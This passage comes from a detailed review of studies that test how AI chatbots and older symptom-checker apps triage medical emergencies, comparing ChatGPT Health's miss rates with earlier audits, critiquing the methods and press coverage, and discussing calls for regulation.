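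Forcing the models to answer with a letter changed the results in both experiments, making the models look worse in the first and better in the second. Neither experiment shows that ChatGPT Health is safe. The product runs with its own settings, possibly on a weaker model than the six in the replication, and 28 misses in 32 answers about asthma need an explanation, whatever the correct urgency label was.

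### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used a similar four-level scale and found a much lower miss rate. It also cites a test of OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool for clinicians, on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. OpenEvidence missed 12.5% of the emergencies, and every miss was on a message that gave only symptoms.

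Their own 112 vignettes cover problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and confusion, with 28 at each level of urgency. GPT-5.4 wrote them and a psychiatrist checked them. Most of the testing took place between 25 and 29 March 2026. Fourteen of the 15 chatbots had come out in the preceding year, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.

The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by recommending assessment within 24–48 hours. Every chatbot was tested on the same 28 emergencies, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 415 separate cases (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Fifty clinicians independently rated the vignettes, and the miss rate was 8.1% for the vignettes that at least three-quarters of them considered emergencies.

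In many of the missed cases, the chatbot's answer identified severe deterioration but listed a classic alarm sign, such as an active intention to die, as absent. ChatGPT Health's reasoning about asthma followed the same pattern. The chatbots' confidence ratings were also high in all 23 misses, so users could not have used them to spot the errors.

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the chatbots differed mainly in where they drew the lines between urgency levels, and much less in how well they ranked cases by urgency. The symptom checkers of 2015 and 2020 differed in much the same way.

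When the researchers removed the definitions of the four levels and asked for a sentence of advice instead of a letter, the chatbots recognized 96.2% of the emergencies, slightly more than before, so requiring a letter doesn't explain the low miss rate. The messages may explain some of it, since they contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words. Few people in a crisis would write messages like that. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a health chatbot, although none of the 15 chatbots was a Microsoft product.

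### When the first message isn't enough

Real users often start with something as short as "I feel dizzy", and a good triage nurse would ask a question before giving any advice. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether chatbots do the same. It rebuilt 500 cases from medical conversations and patients' questions, and split them into stages, with the patient revealing more at each one. At each stage the right response is to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent visit or recommend urgent care. Same-day advice counts as urgent care, so the chatbots could not lose points for saying "today" instead of "now".

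The main results cover 269 stages and 11 models, ranging from HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model from late 2024, to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered every stage twice, once with only the patient's words and once with a brief instruction to be safe and practical.

| With the brief instruction | Urgent cases missed | Professional care recommended unnecessarily |
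|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 14.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9% | 44.7% |

Among the first four models, those that missed fewer urgent cases made more unnecessary referrals. HuatuoGPT-o1 did badly on both measures, so a specialist medical model doesn't necessarily give safer advice. Only 51 of the stages were urgent, so each one changes a miss rate by about two percentage points. The instruction lowered GPT-5.5's miss rate from 15.7% to 9.8% but raised Gemini Flash Lite's from 5.9% to 19.6%.

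The most common failure was giving advice too early. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so in 19.0% of cases without the instruction and 33.5% with it. They usually recommended a non-urgent visit instead. This cautious-sounding advice can end the conversation before the patient mentions the symptom that would have revealed an emergency.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.5, one of the 11 models, sorted the replies into the four responses. One human reviewer agreed with its choices in 95% of a sample, and another agreed in 85%. A length limit may have cut off about 9% of the replies before they reached their main recommendation.

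### People using chatbots themselves

In all these tests, researchers or software wrote the messages. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford, had members of the public write them in a randomized trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what level of care to seek. Three groups could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

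When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Users often left out important details and didn't always take up the chatbot's correct suggestions, which helps to explain the gap. The earlier German trial of Ada and ChatGPT avoided the first problem because its participants saw a finished results screen and typed nothing.

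The Oxford results don't give a miss rate for emergencies comparable to those from the vignette audits, and the models tested are now old. Newer models may be better at drawing out details that people forget to mention, although the 2026 models in CARE-Bench still tended to give advice when they should have asked a question.

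## How are the symptom checker audits cited in the argument over medical chatbots?

Neither of the two main papers in the dispute over ChatGPT Health cites a symptom checker audit. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* has 20 references and the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues has 16, most of them about language models. Yet the dispute was much like earlier ones about symptom checkers, with written cases, a panel of doctors, an alarming miss rate and disagreement over whether the test was fair.

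The audits are cited mainly in papers by researchers who have tested both symptom checkers and chatbots, and in the introductions to chatbot benchmarks. They are used to argue that software for the public has missed emergencies before, that chatbots do better or worse than symptom checkers, that vignettes mislead, or that independent testing should never stop. Some of these arguments fit the data well, and one claims the opposite of what the data show.

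### Software that has missed emergencies before

In the CARE-Bench paper, Hua and colleagues write that the audits "provide the older reference point" for testing triage. They cite the 2015 audit and its 2020 repeat, and say that later studies found "persistent performance limitations over time". That is true of overall accuracy, which barely changed, but it leaves out the most important result for urgent cases, that the share of missed emergencies rose from 21% to 43%.

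The 2015 audit is weak evidence for a warning about false reassurance. The tools it tested missed about a fifth of the emergencies, but they overstated urgency nearly three times as often as they understated it, and anyone who cites the first finding should include the second. The 2020 repeat is much stronger evidence because its tools made the two errors almost equally often. However, one person entered every case, so it is safer to cite it alongside the British audit, in which the tools under-triaged 28% of emergencies.

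*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* (2023), the Brown University study of ChatGPT, Ada and WebMD, draws an analogy between ChatGPT and older symptom checkers. A doctor who consults ChatGPT can catch its mistakes, but a patient usually can't, and the paper adds that "poorly designed and evaluated" symptom checkers could put patients at risk in the same way. The audits support this only as a possibility, because they measured wrong advice and not harm.

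### A review that reversed the finding

In their 2022 review, Nguyen and colleagues write that "the rates of triage errors increase with condition urgency". They cite the 2015 audit and the British audit by Ceney and colleagues, but both found that error rates fell as urgency increased.

| Audit | Correct level of care | Wrong advice of either kind | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (11 tools) | Emergency | 21% | 21% |
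| | Non-emergency | 42% | 10% |
| | Self-care | 54% | 0% |
| British, 2020 | Emergency | 29% | 28% |
| | Urgent | 48% | 29% |
| | Non-urgent | 46% | 13% |
| | Self-care | 51% | 0% |

The tools in both audits gave wrong advice least often in emergencies. Only under-triage was more common in urgent cases, partly because a self-care case cannot be under-triaged. Ceney and colleagues write in their abstract that the safety of the advice fell as urgency rose, and Nguyen and colleagues may have read "safety" as "accuracy". The 2020 repeat would not have supported the claim that accuracy fell with urgency either, since its apps gave wrong advice in 43% of emergencies, 28% of non-emergencies and 54% of self-care cases.

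The same review also misreports diagnosis figures from the British audit as triage figures. It says that only 51% of triage decisions were correct, with a range of 22–72% between tools. In the audit, the tools listed the right disease among their top five in 51% of cases, and 22–72% was the range for listing it first. Their triage accuracy was 57.7%, with a range of 35.6–90%.

The mistake matters because Nguyen and colleagues put the diagnosis figures in a summary table beside the error rates of nurses and doctors. In the same table, they write that no study had reported a specific under-triage rate for symptom checkers. But two of the audits they cite contain the numbers needed to calculate one, which comes to 17% (78 of 449 results) in the British audit and 20% (118 of 600) in the 2020 repeat. These rates are close to the top of the 10–19% range that the review gives for primary care, although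 about a third of the vignettes were emergencies and ordinary callers seldom have one. Both mistakes make symptom checkers look worse, so they don't seem to reflect bias from the researchers' ties to companies that make triage tools.

### Are chatbots worse than the older tools?

The Brown University team concluded in 2023 that Ada and WebMD "performed better overall than ChatGPT". A major strength of the study is that every tool got the same patients' symptoms. But the triage comparison included only 37 patients, and ChatGPT 4.0 agreed with the physicians more often than either symptom checker did. The only statistically significant gap in unsafe advice was between Ada and the older ChatGPT 3.5. The result is weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026.

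ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies in January 2026, and the symptom checker apps of 2020 missed 43%. The two tests had little in common, so the difference doesn't show that the chatbot is worse.

| | ChatGPT Health, 2026 | Symptom checkers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 1 | 17 |
| Emergency vignettes | 4, on two conditions | 15, on 15 conditions |
| Levels of urgency | 4 | 3 |
| How the tool got its information | One fixed message, with no questions allowed | A research assistant answered the tool's questions |
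| What counted as a miss | Choosing the letter for "24–48 hours" or for something slower | Advice that the researchers classed as non-emergency care or self-care |
| Emergencies missed | 33 of 64 (52%) | 86 of 202 (43%) |

Asthma made up half of the emergency cases used to test the chatbot, but only one in 15 of those used to test the apps. If the 2020 audit had included only asthma and one other condition, its miss rate could have varied widely depending on the other condition.

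The two panels also disagreed about what counts as an emergency. Advice to see a doctor tomorrow about a possible clot in the leg would be a missed emergency in the 2015 audit and its 2020 repeat, which used the same answers, but correct in the ChatGPT Health study.

This affects 24 vignettes, for which the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the slower option in 72.7% of its answers to them. A panel that classed all 24 as emergencies needing immediate care would have found a miss rate of about 70% across the 28 vignettes. A panel that called them emergencies but still accepted the slower option would have found about 8%. Both assumptions are extreme, but they change the miss rate without any change in the chatbot's answers.

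The 43% figure also depends on which apps are counted. It covers only the 17 apps that could recommend self-care, and the median app among all 22 missed about 48% of emergencies, close to the chatbot's 52%. Nearly all the misses were recommendations of non-emergency care, a category that covers anything from a doctor's visit tomorrow to one next month. Nobody can convert the apps' results to the chatbot's four levels without knowing the time limits.

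Newer figures are also hard to compare with those for the apps. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on questions about breathing and lung problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk answers (8%), compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The researchers had decided beforehand which alternatives to the best answer were acceptable, so a reply could differ from the reference level without counting as an error. Because of that rule, the 8% rate doesn't show that chatbots now beat the apps of 2020. The results do allow a rough comparison of the three models, which all answered the same questions.

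### Do vignettes flatter the tools or harm them?

Hamish Fraser's team at Brown argued against vignettes in 2022, before chatbots were an issue. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, they wrote that vignette studies "do not reproduce the experience of patients using a symptom checker". They saw this as a reason for more caution, because real patients' stories may be harder to diagnose than textbook ones.

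OpenAI used much the same argument in 2026 to play down a bad result. The argument helps the company only if ChatGPT Health does better in real use than in the test. The Mount Sinai team assumed it does worse in real use, and called the miss rate they measured a probable lower bound.

Two studies support opposite sides of the argument on different points, though neither measured missed emergencies well. Kopka's group found that symptom checkers gave correct advice more often on patients' own Reddit posts than on the 2015 vignettes, which suggests that textbook cases can make a tool look worse. That comparison mostly concerns the content of the cases. In the Oxford trial, members of the public using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots did alone with the full scenario, which suggests that a test without real users makes a tool look better. The difference there concerns who uses the chatbot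 and what they do with its reply.

In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), the Mount Sinai team defends vignettes as "established methodology" and points to evaluations of language models, including OpenAI's own HealthBench. Symptom checker audits would have been an older precedent, but citing them could also have weakened the defense, because El-Osta and colleagues had concluded from theirs that vignettes were "largely unsuitable" for the purpose. The editors also asked for data on how people actually use ChatGPT Health, and the team replied that none were available.

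Fraile Navarro and colleagues could also have used the audits. They warn that a benchmark can end up "measuring the instrument as much as the model", and their physician disagreed with the reference answer for asthma. El-Osta and colleagues had already reported the same problem in 2022, when GPs who judged the same vignettes disagreed widely about which were emergencies.

Schmieding and colleagues take a middle position that suits both symptom checkers and chatbots. They expect vignette audits to "remain essential" because such audits are quick and repeatable, but only as a first step to identify the best tools. They say researchers should then test those tools with patients who enter their own complaints.

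### What people said in 2026

The study appeared on 23 February. Four days later, Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the study reflected neither typical use nor how the product is designed to work. The article also quoted Alex Ruani, a doctoral researcher in health misinformation at University College London, who called the findings "unbelievably dangerous" and said that being told to wait 48 hours during an asthma attack could be fatal. But the Mount Sinai researchers said that people need not abandon AI health tools.

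Doctors who commented mostly advised patients not to rely on the chatbots. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote that patients should not currently use public language models for diagnosis or triage. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Lin concluded that chatbots must get much better at asking questions, because patients don't know which details matter. This fits the CARE-Bench results, in which models often gave advice when they should have asked for more information. Lin's article doesn't mention symptom checkers, although it appeared on the website of the American Academy of Family Physicians, whose own flow-chart tool was one of the 23 in the 2015 audit.

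Some of the reporting was wrong. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* has an accurate headline, but the article says that ChatGPT under-triaged "more than half the cases it was presented with". The 52% under-triage rate applies only to emergencies. Of all 960 answers, about 46 (5%) were less urgent than the physicians would accept. The article also says that ChatGPT suggested staying at home or booking a routine appointment for some problems that needed immediate hospital care. In every miss on the four emergency vignettes, ChatGPT advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

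Digital Health made the opposite kind of mistake, reporting that 64.8% of people with minor problems were "incorrectly told to seek immediate medical care". ChatGPT Health sent that share to a doctor unnecessarily, but mostly for an appointment in the next few weeks, and it sent none of them to an emergency department. The article also describes a "suffocating" woman whom the chatbot sent to a later appointment in 84% of attempts. The nearest figure in the study is 84.8%, which is the share of all the misses that concerned asthma. The chatbot missed the asthma case 88% of the time. The patient in the asthma vignette could still speak in full sentences.

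Azeem Majeed, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, told Pulse that AI triage tools were "not yet sufficiently reliable" to guide decisions about urgent care. Majeed was also one of El-Osta's co-authors in 2022, when the team concluded that Healthily was generally safe, although it had missed 24% of emergency tests, and that vignettes were a poor way to measure such tools. Pulse mentions neither conclusion. Majeed's two judgements about safety are compatible, since 52% is much worse than 24%, but the 2022 paper gives good reasons to doubt that either number is precise.

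Enrico Coiera has twice objected that a small set of written cases could not support a large claim about medical software, once to a company's embarrassment and once to a company's liking. In 2018, Coiera, Fraser and David Wong wrote in the Lancet that Babylon's internal test did not show that its program could outperform doctors. In 2026, as a co-author of the replication, Coiera argued that the Mount Sinai test did not give a reliable miss rate for chatbots.

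OpenAI kept changing the product. In June it said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users, now performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, 2026). In late July it rolled out a space called Health in ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reported that hundreds of millions of people a week were asking ChatGPT about their health. The Mount Sinai team had tested a version that ran on GPT-5 mini, so the team's 52% figure may no longer describe what users get, though OpenAI's scores on its own evaluations can't settle whether it does.

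### Calls for testing, and who acts on them

Audit authors have asked for outside scrutiny for years. Ceney and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "external validation and regulation are urgently required", and Schmieding and colleagues wanted resources to audit the tools "continuously and independently". The ChatGPT Health paper goes further and suggests that consumer health AI "may warrant premarket safety evaluation requirements analogous to medical devices". It supports this by citing a guideline on how to report early clinical studies of decision support systems, though the British audit would have been more relevant.

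The audits make a better case for repeated testing than for a single test before launch. Only eight of the 15 triage tools from 2015 were still available in 2020, and the share of emergencies that the tools caught fell sharply while their overall accuracy stayed about the same. A company could pass a test before launch and then make its product less cautious in an update. Schmieding and colleagues proposed a shared store of machine-readable vignettes so that software could run the audits automatically. Developers can tune their tools to public cases, so CARE-Bench keeps about half of its test cases behind an access agreement. The audits don't settle whether the law should require such tests, because they can show that tools miss emergencies but not which rule would prevent it.

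There is little sign that regulators or other official bodies rely on the audits. Schmieding and colleagues note that the World Health Organization's 2021 report on AI for health mentions symptom checkers only as a tool for outbreaks. England launched NHS 111 online before Chambers and colleagues published their review of the evidence. Wallace and colleagues describe governments building symptom checkers into their health services to relieve pressure on them. The British device regulator took up complaints about Babylon's app in response to David Watkins, who had collected examples of the app's mistakes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues write that vignette benchmarks "increasingly inform regulatory discussion", but they cite only a reporting guideline and an article that two of them wrote.

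Regulators would also need a limit on errors to enforce, and the researchers have not given them one. Nguyen and colleagues decided that the evidence was too thin to recommend an acceptable error rate, and a year later Riboli-Sasco and colleagues called for agreement on one. The British government is meanwhile going ahead with a "GP in your pocket" feature in the NHS App, which Pulse reports will handle non-urgent questions by 2028. But a patient who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion would consider the question non-urgent.
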